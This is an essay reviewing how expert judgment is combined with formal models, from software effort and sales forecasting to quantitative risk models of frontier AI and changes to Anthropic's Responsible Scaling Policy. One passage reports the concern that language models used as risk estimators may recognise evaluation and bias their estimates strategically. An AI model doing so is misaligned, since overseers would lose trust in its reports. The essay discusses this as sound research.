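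The company in the third study, by Kitchenham, Pfleeger and colleagues (2002), used expert judgment for some projects and an average of two or more methods for others. The experts were slightly more accurate, but they may have had the simplest projects. Ihsine and Ihsine used data from this company to test the effect of always averaging its own estimate with those of three models. The typical error would have grown from a factor of about 1.27 to about 1.58. Weights fitted to past errors did much less harm, because they put about 90% of the weight on the company's estimate, but they did not reduce its average error. Only 72% of the company's recorded estimates came from expert judgment, according to Jørgensen's 2004 review, so some of the others may already have been combinations.

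The fourth study, MacDonell and Shepperd's *Combining techniques to optimize effort predictions in software project management* (2003), is the most encouraging. It compared project managers' estimates with two models fitted to the company's own data. When one of the three methods did badly on a task, at least one of the others tended to do much better. A plain average of all three beat the best single method in one test set and narrowly lost to it in the other. This is expected, because averaging helps less when one method is much worse than the others, and the experts' total error was 23% larger than the best model's in the first set and 84% larger in the second.

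Jørgensen concludes that combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method. Averaging is useful when a company does not know beforehand which method will be best, and MacDonell and Shepperd could not find a rule for predicting which one would be.

### Half model, half manager

Combining experts with models has succeeded more clearly in business forecasting. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five forecasting situations in which managers and simple statistical models made separate forecasts. In all five, a combination beat both the manager and the model. On average, its R², the share of variation in the outcomes that the forecasts account for, was 0.09 higher than that of the better single forecast, a gain of 16%. These figures imply that R² rose from about 0.56 to about 0.65. Blattberg and Hoch also assessed a simple rule that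 weights the model and the manager equally.

Wang and colleagues report that simple averages, which ignore what is known about each forecaster's accuracy, are hard to beat, even for methods that should be better in theory. Forecasters call this the "forecast combination puzzle". The usual explanation is that weights fitted to a small number of past cases partly reflect chance, which is also the explanation Dawes gave for equal weights in formulas.

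Ihsine and Ihsine also tested combinations of three models on three more sets of projects, none of which included human estimates. Every method of combining the models reduced the average error, by between 1% and 9%, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Weighting estimators equally seems to be a reasonable default when they are about equally good, but a bad one when a company has strong evidence that one of them is much better.

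Wang and colleagues cite work by Elliott and Timmermann (2004) showing that the best weights can also change substantially when an error in one direction is worse than an error in the other. Blattberg and Hoch's results therefore don't show that the expert and the model should get equal weight in a safety decision, where underestimating a risk may be far worse than overestimating it.

### Other ways to combine judgment and formulas

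Experts can also supply some of a model's inputs and leave the final calculation to the formula, instead of averaging their estimates with the model's. The doctors did this when they recorded features of biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease. A study by Walkerden and Jeffery (1999), which Jørgensen reviews, tested this approach on software projects. Twenty-five students chose the past projects most similar to a new one and estimated how much effort the new one would take. Their own estimates had an error of 56%. When a formula calculated the estimates from the projects they chose, the error was 39%, compared with 46% for the best purely formal model. Some students chose sensible projects but then made simple arithmetic mistakes, such as reasoning that 250 hours of work for a team of two meant 500 hours each.

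A company can also fit a model to an expert's past judgments, a method called judgmental bootstrapping. Goldberg's formulas for predicting clinicians' judgments are the classic example. But such a model keeps the expert's systematic errors and may not work on unfamiliar cases. Hardy, Zhang and Hullman (2025) distinguish between predicting sales at a new shop in a market where a company already has many and at its first shop in a different country. A model of how managers judged the old shops may leave out whatever makes the new country different.

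The most common arrangement in business forecasting is for software to produce a forecast and for people to change it.

### Which adjustments help

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, people's adjustments made the forecasts more accurate on average. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy more than small ones, which often reduced it. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests a bias towards optimism.

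*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), the working paper behind that article, gives more detail on three manufacturers and a retailer. In the table, "small" adjustments are those below the median size.

| Adjustment | Small ones in the right direction | Large ones in the right direction | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
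| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% | 29% | 40% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% | 47% | 27% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% | 32% | 65% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% | 41% | 29% |

The manufacturers' upward adjustments were less harmful than they appear in the table. Their median error fell from 20% to 18%, so a minority of very bad adjustments must have raised the average. Percentage errors also penalise forecasts that are too high more than those that are too low. The retailer's upward adjustments look bad on either measure, but its staff often confused predicting sales with deciding how much stock to order, so some high forecasts may reflect a wish to avoid running out rather than a misjudgment of demand.

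Small adjustments often went in the wrong direction, but cancelling them generally made forecasts worse. Fildes and colleagues tested this on later forecasts from the same companies by cancelling the smaller half of the adjustments. Average errors grew in three of the four groups and barely changed in the fourth. The errors grew because many of the small downward adjustments had been in the right direction, though not large enough.

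Taking the midpoint between the software's forecast and the adjusted one reduced the average error when managers had adjusted upward, often by too much, but increased it when they had adjusted downward. This was not a fair test of Blattberg and Hoch's rule, because the managers had seen the software's forecast before making their own, so the midpoint only halved their adjustments.

A correction fitted to past adjustments worked better. The researchers estimated how much of each company's adjustments to count, separately for upward and downward ones. For example, if sales had averaged only 40 units above the original forecast when planners added 100, the company would count 40% of any future increase, so a change from 1,000 units to 1,300 would become 1,120. On later forecasts, the correction reduced the average error in all four groups. For the manufacturers' upward adjustments, though, it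 only reduced the error from 43% to 33%, slightly worse than the 32% that the software's unadjusted forecasts would have given.

Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, describes work by Brau and colleagues in which a program detected the bias in people's adjustments to software forecasts and then corrected for it. The corrected forecasts were more accurate than ordinary adjusted forecasts in the laboratory and, in most cases, in the field. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) also found that such a correction helped. It found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. In a related conference abstract covering about 147,000 forecasts, Goodwin and Fildes report that adjustments typically improved forecasts for only around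 half of the products.

Economists have a better record of adjusting model forecasts. The Boston Fed's *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared unadjusted forecasts of the American economy from statistical models with forecasts that economists had adjusted. The adjustments improved accuracy more often than not, with some important exceptions. An economist who adjusts a few closely watched forecasts may have better reasons for each change than a planner who reviews hundreds of products a month.

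### Whether to see the model's output first

An expert who sees a model's figure first may use it as an anchor. Fildes and colleagues found that managers at the companies they studied generally gave the software's forecast too much weight, although at two of the companies it was often less accurate than assuming sales would stay the same. In an earlier laboratory study by Goodwin and Fildes (1999), people instead ignored the statistical forecast when adjusting for a sales promotion, which was also a mistake.

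Anchoring also gives the model extra weight without anyone noticing. Suppose a model's estimate is 100 hours and an expert working alone would have estimated 200, for an average of 150. If the expert sees the model's figure first and moves halfway towards it, to 150, the average falls to 125. The model then has three-quarters of the weight, although the procedure appears to weight the two equally.

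Anchoring does only moderate harm when the expert and the model are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The anchored combination is 14% more accurate than either alone, compared with 19% when the two estimates are made independently. If the model's typical error is twice the expert's, the anchored combination is 59% worse than the expert alone, compared with 24% worse for an average of estimates made independently. Whether the expert gives an estimate before or after seeing the model's therefore matters most when the model is bad, which is also when the company most needs an independent opinion.

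Having the expert estimate first creates a different problem if the same person then operates the model. In the experiment by Kusters and colleagues, the project leaders had already committed to an estimate when they chose the models' inputs, which Jørgensen notes may have affected how they used the models. A leader who expects 28 months can choose ratings that produce a result of about 28 months, and the model will then appear to confirm the leader's estimate.

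None of the four software studies varied the order, so they don't show how large either effect is. Experts in Myrtveit and Stensrud's study estimated first and improved their estimates a great deal after seeing a model, but no group saw the model from the start.

### Structured elicitation

Experts can anchor on each other's estimates as well as on a model's. In an ordinary meeting, a confident or senior person may give an estimate first, and the others may adjust theirs towards it. Structured elicitation tries to prevent this while still letting people share information.

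The oldest widely used protocol is Delphi, which the American research organisation RAND developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe how it works:

1. The experts receive the same briefing and each privately writes down an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the arguments for high and low figures.
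3. The experts privately revise their estimates.
4. The facilitator repeats the process until the estimates stop changing much, then combines them.

Rowe and Wright's (1999) review found Delphi more accurate than averaging the experts' first estimates in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it was more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the size of the benefit for real experts is less certain. Three rounds of Delphi typically take three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz, and by then an AI developer may have a newer model to assess. To save time, Lorenz and Fritz had language models play the experts.

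Software teams use a much faster protocol called planning poker. After the team discusses what a task involves, each person chooses a numbered card (such as 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13) as an estimate, and everyone reveals their cards at once. The people with the highest and lowest numbers explain their reasoning, and the team repeats the process until it agrees. Only the first round is fully independent, and nobody is anonymous, so people can still defer to a senior colleague in later rounds.

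Moløkken-Østvold, Haugen and Benestad (2008) tested planning poker on half of the tasks in a real software project. The estimates each group agreed on after discussion were less optimistic and more accurate than the average of its members' first estimates. But they were no more accurate than individual developers' estimates for the other half of the tasks. Discussion seems to have worked better than averaging, but it is unclear whether the extra time gave the company better estimates. The study covered only one project, and the two halves contained different tasks.

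The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") combines experts' estimates without requiring them to agree. Each expert first investigates the question alone, then gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how likely the true value is to fall within the range. Asking for the extremes first is meant to stop people from settling on a best guess and then drawing a narrow range around it. The group next discusses the anonymous answers, mainly to clear up differences in meaning and share evidence. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

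Before averaging, the facilitator converts the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 60 hours, with a 70% chance that the true value lies between 40 and 100. The facilitator turns this into a 90% range by multiplying the distance on each side of the best guess by 90/70, which gives about 34 to 111 hours. This adjustment can't correct an expert who was wrong to be 70% sure.

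Hemming and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people in eight groups to use IDEA to predict 14 future measurements and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individuals' estimates, and the second round improved the estimates. The study is better evidence for pooling and discussing estimates than for the specific format of IDEA's questions.

### Cooke's method and the dispute over weights

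Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range, with a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above.

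The method gives each expert a calibration score and an information score. The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's results would be if all the expert's stated probabilities were correct. The information score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrow. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff.

An expert who gives 90% ranges for 20 questions gets a perfect calibration score of 1 if one true value falls below the ranges, one falls above, and nine fall within them on each side of the median. A second expert with four true values below the ranges, four above, and six within them on each side of the median would score about 0.006. The second expert's ranges contained the truth 60% of the time, and many software professionals do no better. Cooke's method would give almost all the weight to the first expert, even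 if the second had much narrower ranges.

Researchers dispute whether performance weights predict who will be right on the questions that matter. Weights can easily do well on the questions used to set them, so a fair comparison has to test them on different questions. Clemen (2008) did this for 14 studies by leaving out one question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of the studies, and chance alone would produce nine or more wins about one time in five. Cooke objected that the procedure was biased against his method, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question.

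Colson and Cooke (2017) examined 33 newer studies, using 80% of the questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test them. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 26 of the studies, which is very unlikely to be luck. However, the paper's measure rewards narrow ranges as well as good calibration, and equal weighting gives wide ranges when experts disagree. Whether that is a fault depends on the decision, because a wide range can accurately reflect how little the experts collectively know.

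Performance weights probably help when experts differ greatly in skill and the test questions closely resemble the real one. Checking the weights against other test questions can't confirm that resemblance. An expert who is well calibrated about last year's cyberattacks may be poorly calibrated about attacks that use an unreleased AI model. If the organisers can't write convincing test questions, equal weights are easier to defend.

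### Recording estimates and limiting overrides

The case for recording independent estimates rests more on arithmetic than on direct experiments, but recording them takes little effort. An AI developer could ask each assessor to write down a probability of harm before showing anyone the risk model's result. A different person should choose the model's inputs, and the developer should decide in advance how it will combine the figures. In his 2004 guidelines, Jørgensen similarly recommends estimating a software project both as a whole and by adding up its parts, with each estimate made independently of the other.

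The first estimates are worth keeping even if people later change their minds. Without them, nobody can tell whether five assessors who agree reached the same view separately or followed the first person to speak. They can also be used to check whether revisions usually improve the estimates.

*Judgmental adjustments*, from the OTexts forecasting textbook, recommends adjusting a model's forecast only with significant additional information or strong evidence that a change is needed. But in an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1995), cited by Fildes and colleagues, participants kept making unnecessary adjustments even though a display showed them that these were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Showing people their record may therefore not be enough to stop unnecessary adjustments.

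Fildes and colleagues suggest requiring forecasters to choose a reason for each adjustment from a standard list, which would discourage adjustments based on weak information and let the company learn which reasons are reliable. Three of the four companies already had software with space for notes, but forecasters filled it in so haphazardly that they could not use the notes to explain their past adjustments.

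Correcting adjustments by formula gives the best results in sales forecasting, but has drawbacks. Forecasters may put in less effort if they know that a program will change their figures, or exaggerate to cancel out the correction. The method also needs many past adjustments with known outcomes. The four companies had more than 12,000. An AI developer makes only a few major release decisions a year and may never find out whether an override was right. The developer could still require stronger reasons for overrides that favour release than for those that favour delay, since the sales forecasters' most damaging changes were the optimistic ones.

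## Quantitative risk models of frontier AI and the experts who supply their numbers

Structured elicitation takes a lot of experts' time, but formal risk models of frontier AI depend on it because nobody has measured most of the quantities in them. The most detailed published models cover cyberattacks and come mainly from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management.

### How to build a risk model

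Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Split each scenario into parameters that someone can estimate: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage.
3. Estimate each parameter for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
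4. Choose benchmarks that indicate how much an AI model could help.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change as AI models reach higher levels on those benchmarks.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

The paper's lists of attackers, targets and methods allow 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues drop the implausible ones and mostly keep those that have happened before.

An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier ones. If a fraudster has a 50% chance of getting into a company's email, a 40% chance of then finding a suitable invoice to alter, and a 10% chance that the company pays it, the overall chance is 2%. Smaller steps are usually easier to estimate. But if the attack is split too far, two experts may picture different ways of getting into the email account, and their combined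 figures may not describe any attack that could happen.

The fifth step connects test scores to harm. The analysts pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, experts imagine an AI model that can reliably solve it and every easier task but usually fails at harder ones. They then follow the IDEA protocol to estimate the parameter, assuming attackers can use this AI model. The analysts can then enter a new AI model's scores and get a risk estimate without consulting the experts again.

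The simulation turns each estimate into a probability distribution. It then draws a value from each distribution and multiplies the values, repeating this many times. For quantities with no natural upper limit, the mean of the distribution follows the PERT formula used in software planning, so here too an underestimated maximum makes the result too low.

### A worked example

Suppose analysts want to estimate annual losses from invoice fraud. The figures in this table are invented.

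| Parameter | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 1,000 | 1,200 | 600 to 2,400 |
| Attempts per criminal per year | 50 | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 1.5% to 6% |
| Loss per success | $20,000 | $25,000 | $12,500 to $50,000 |

Multiplying the four figures gives an annual loss of $20 million without AI and $90 million with it. No parameter more than doubles, but the loss becomes 4.5 times as large.

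Each range runs from half the best guess to twice the best guess. With every parameter at the bottom of its range, the annual loss would be $5.6 million, and with every parameter at the top it would be $1.44 billion. If the errors are independent, neither extreme is likely, because some estimates will be too high and others too low. If the errors also follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the loss is $22.5 million to $360 million, or within a factor of four of the best guess.

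But the errors may well be related. An expert who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on all four parameters. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the 90% range would be the full $5.6 million to $1.44 billion. The expected loss (the average over all simulated outcomes) would rise from about $130 million to about $370 million, even with the same best guesses.

Overconfidence also affects the estimate. Software professionals' 90% ranges contain the truth only about 65% of the time. If the same were true of the ranges in the table, and the errors were independent, a realistic 90% range for the annual loss would be about $8 million to $1 billion.

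### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, from an amateur redirecting invoices to a state stealing missile designs from a defence contractor. It used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

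They compared attackers without AI, attackers using the best AI models of about October 2025, and attackers using a hypothetical AI model that could do every task in the benchmarks. With the October 2025 models, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in invoice fraud. With the hypothetical model, losses were significantly higher still. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the hypothetical case may now be more relevant. No single parameter explained the increases across the nine scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause.

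In the other two scenarios, espionage by a state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimates implied that AI reduced the risk. One possible reason is that AI tools mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction came from how the estimates expressed uncertainty. The ranges for attackers without AI were often lopsided, while those for attackers with AI were narrower and more symmetrical. Suppose the best guess is two attacks a year in both cases, but the minimum and maximum are 1 and 15 without AI and 1 and 3 with it. By the PERT formula, the mean falls from four attacks to two, so AI seems to halve the number of attacks even though the best guess is the same.

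Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers in decisions. They think the results are more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first.

### How far the experts disagreed

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten parameters and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then reconsider them after a discussion. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates while playing five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

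The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. The disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI model became more capable. Some of the experts' disagreement was about how crime works. Several argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware group is not technical, since one group, LockBit, asked new members for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, published ransomware code. Many found it hard to infer from a hacking benchmark whether AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom.

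An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to be less sure of it. Murray and colleagues therefore checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for one parameter at all five levels of AI ability.

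When Claude replaced these experts, its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. After the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the experts' estimates as with Claude's. The eight scenarios that relied on Claude may therefore also understate the risk, but there is no human panel to compare them with.

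### Judgment inside the models

A computer does the final calculation in these models, but people or language models supply most of the inputs. Even the use of benchmark scores involves a debatable choice, because the experts' answers assume that an AI model can solve every task up to some level of difficulty and nothing harder. Real AI models don't behave this way. The best system for which Murray and colleagues had detailed BountyBench results had solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in their list of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest.

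The system had solved five tasks, two of the 14 easiest and three much harder ones. The researchers added up the five tasks' difficulty ranks, which gave 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would take the total past 113, so they treated the system as able to solve tasks 1 to 14. This rule is mechanical, but someone had to invent it, and a rule based on the hardest task solved would have put the system at 41 instead of 14.

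There is also no record of AI catastrophes to calibrate the models against, whereas a company could have corrected much of COCOMO's error using data from its own finished projects. Even ordinary cyberattacks are poorly documented, because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. This problem may get worse. As more attackers use AI, it will be harder to know what they could have done without it, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a September report on a workshop with 22 experts, points out.

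### How accurate the experts are

There is little direct evidence on whether experts can supply good numbers for these models. In one small test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to the three false ones. That suggests a reviewer can catch some bad estimates, which is easier than producing good ones.

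The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger study of whether AI could help someone cause an epidemic. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI had gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

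AI models were already very good at this kind of task. According to *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, they outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, even on questions from the virologists' own specialties. This doesn't show that they could match a top team, and the forecast also assumed other abilities. Still, a developer could easily have mistaken 0.3% for the current risk and 1.5% for a distant possibility. Someone has to keep checking whether the conditions in such a forecast have been met.

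Events are unlikely to show soon whether either percentage was right. A decade without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate, because the chance of such a decade is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%.

Researchers can score experts sooner on narrower questions. In August 2025 an organisation called Active Site told the Forecasting Research Institute about a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do molecular biology in a laboratory. For the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts answered questions about the trial. The plan was to record their predictions of the results and how different results would change their estimates of biological risk. A trial like this can test an expert's estimate of uplift,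 but not of how many people would try to cause an epidemic.

Experts can be wrong even on the narrower question. The economists and machine-learning experts who forecast the result of METR's 2025 trial wrongly expected AI to speed up the programmers.

### Language models as substitute experts

Few people know both AI and either biology or cybersecurity well, and a panel of them can take months to produce estimates for one scenario. Language models can produce such estimates far more quickly. As Murray and colleagues argue, the models would be useful even if they were only as accurate as human experts.

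Lorenz and Fritz first tested their panels of language models on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' results, and asked it to estimate the missing figure. Across three benchmarks, panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other agents. The panels did much worse when Lorenz and Fritz also hid the names of the agents and the benchmarks, so the panels were relying on knowledge about AI models and not just on patterns in the numbers.

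This shows that the panels can predict benchmark scores, but a risk model also requires a separate estimate of what those scores mean for crime. The panels' ranges were also unreliable. The ranges they considered plausible included the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz compared the language models with people on questions without known answers. In an earlier study, two panels of cybersecurity experts had estimated the chance that attackers could develop malware with help from increasingly capable AI. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were within 5 points of the first human panel's, and the Opus 4.1 panel's were 12.8 points away. Agreement with experts is a weak test when the experts disagree this much, because a language model that matches one panel has to differ from the other.

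The choice of language model can also raise or lower the result. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, Opus 4.1 tended to predict larger effects than GPT-5.1 for the most capable AI models. In the original study, Sonnet 4.5's estimates of quantities were well below those of the human experts.

Giving one language model several roles does little to create independent opinions. After discussion, panellists with different roles but the same underlying model differed by 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 points for panellists with the same role but different models. Five copies of Claude that agree are therefore closer to one opinion than to five, and averaging their estimates removes little error. Averaging similar models of software effort doesn't help much for the same reason.

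One advantage of a language model is that researchers can easily question it again. In the ransomware study, the panels' first estimates of the ransom were lower than the figure for attacks without AI. Their written reasoning showed that most panellists had multiplied the average payment of $550,000 by the 30% chance that a victim pays, both given in the briefing, although the question was only about the size of the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. Reassembling a human panel to fix one ambiguous question would have been much harder.

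By 2024, language models were approaching the accuracy of human crowds on ordinary questions about future events. Lorenz and Fritz cite one study that achieved this by letting models look up relevant information, and another that did so by combining the forecasts of several models.

That makes it harder to dismiss language models as forecasters. But researchers can eventually check the answers to such questions and find out which methods work, which they can't do for the annual risk of an AI-assisted epidemic.

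Jackson and colleagues also object that the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. As AI models get better at recognising when someone is evaluating them, their estimates may become biased, perhaps strategically. A developer could reduce this danger by using another company's model, although the two may share blind spots. Policymakers may also trust human experts more, even where language models are equally accurate.

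### What the models leave out

Some of the people who build these models share the doubts about them. Malcolm Murray, first author of both SaferAI papers, also co-wrote the workshop report. Workshop participants noted that any set of scenarios covers only some of the ways an AI model could cause harm, so many current methods may give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a danger is serious, but a developer needs an upper bound to justify a release.

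The nine cyber models do not give a reliable lower bound on risk, even for the scenarios they cover. They leave out new defences, which would reduce the risk. They also assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, which overstates the risk if the safeguards work.

Rare disasters are another weakness. Murray and colleagues ask experts for their uncertainty about the average harm, and think this probably understates the total when a few attacks cause most of the damage. In the invented example, the average loss per successful fraud was $25,000. If one success in 100,000 spread through a payment network and cost $10 billion, the average would rise to $125,000. An expert who had studied thousands of ordinary frauds might never have seen such a case.

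A more detailed model is not necessarily more accurate. Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters form ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten parameters form 45. Most current risk models assume the parameters are independent, but an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. In the fraud example, correlated errors nearly tripled the expected loss. Workshop participants worried that a very detailed model built on poor data would give a false sense of accuracy.

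They found no full solution to the lack of outcomes against which to test the risk models. One partial solution is to compare a single parameter with the result of an uplift trial. Another is to check whether small changes in a model's inputs change its conclusions, though a stable model can still be wrong.

The participants also favoured using several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Suppose two models give estimates of annual losses that differ by a factor of ten, but the same safeguard prevents the most harm in both. A developer could then be more confident about which safeguard to add first, but would still not know whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

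### The case for using them

A developer has to judge these risks somehow, and a risk model lets outsiders examine the assumptions behind that judgment more easily than an expert's bare verdict does. Someone who thinks AI would double the number of criminals in the fraud example, instead of raising it by a fifth, can change that figure and see the expected annual loss rise by two-thirds. Boehm saw much the same advantage in models of software effort.

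Numbers also make it easier to find out that a model is wrong. If it predicts a tenfold increase in damage and no such increase occurs, the analysts know to revise it. A prediction of "significant" uplift is much harder to disprove. Murray and colleagues say that one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial rise in attacks per attacker once AI can complete all of BountyBench, and that security firms should be able to detect a rise that large. It would be hard to prove that AI caused the rise, but its absence would count against the model.

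Sensitivity analysis can show which uncertainty is most worth reducing. If the number of criminals in the fraud example could be wrong by a factor of ten instead of two, and the errors were independent, the 90% range for the annual loss would be about $7 million to $1.2 billion. Research that established the number of criminals would narrow the range to between $27 million and $299 million, while research that established the chance of success would hardly change it. Jørgensen's objection to sensitivity analysis in software still applies, because the result is useful only if the model correctly represents the relationships between its parameters.

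A shared risk model could also help compare AI models from different developers. If two companies entered their scores on the same benchmarks, differences in estimated risk would come from the scores and not from one company having more cautious experts. Some errors would also cancel out. If the risk model included twice as many criminals as there really are, both companies' estimates would double, but the ratio between them would stay the same. However, the companies would have to run the tests in the same way, and workshop participants noted that the field lacks standard templates for reporting results.

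Comparing a risk with a fixed limit is harder, because a shared error no longer cancels out. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which require that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. A developer would need a risk model with accurate absolute figures to use a limit like that for AI, and the nine cyber models don't yet provide them.

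## What company policies and the EU code let decide a release

Companies' safety policies mostly describe capability thresholds, list what should happen when an AI model reaches one, and name the people who judge whether it has. They mostly don't compare a calculated risk with a fixed limit. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI.

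### Anthropic's policy before 2026

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the closest to a formal procedure. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy also fixed some details of the testing, such as spending 1% of computing power on drawing out a model's abilities and leaving a sixfold "scaling buffer" below each dangerous level.

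Much of this precision lasted only a year. In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required its staff to make a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also dropped the 1% and sixfold rules, because nobody could confidently predict how large a buffer had to be. The company's own review, posted on its page about the policy (Anthropic, 2026), found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

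People were already deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the policy fixed what had to happen next. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards "that will keep risks below acceptable levels", but it did not define "acceptable" with a number.

The commitment also had an exception. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could loosen them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore describe the commitment as conditional all along, although many people thought it was binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

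### The 2026 rewrite and the reasons for it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It had previously committed to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing more capable models, but the new version makes this a recommendation for the industry.

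Under the recommendations, a developer should now make a "strong argument" that, for example, its users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, instead of following a list of exact safeguards for each level. Anthropic acknowledges that this is a problem because developers may have very different ideas of what a good risk assessment is. It would prefer third parties to judge the arguments.

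The main justification in the policy is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The total risk could then be higher than if nobody had paused. Whether it would be higher depends on how far behind the competitors are and on whether a pause would persuade governments to act.

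Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more emphasis on flaws in the old design. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop unilaterally, since he saw no realistic way to have the required security ready in time. This put pressure on staff to conclude that the model had not crossed it. Karnofsky doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he worried about the effect on its risk assessments.

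Jørgensen objected to Boehm that pressure can shift to the judgments that go into a formal procedure. A strict rule can make this worse by giving an honest judgment more serious consequences. If a team thinks there is a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and saying so would halt the company for a year, it has a strong reason to look for evidence that brings the figure below 50%.

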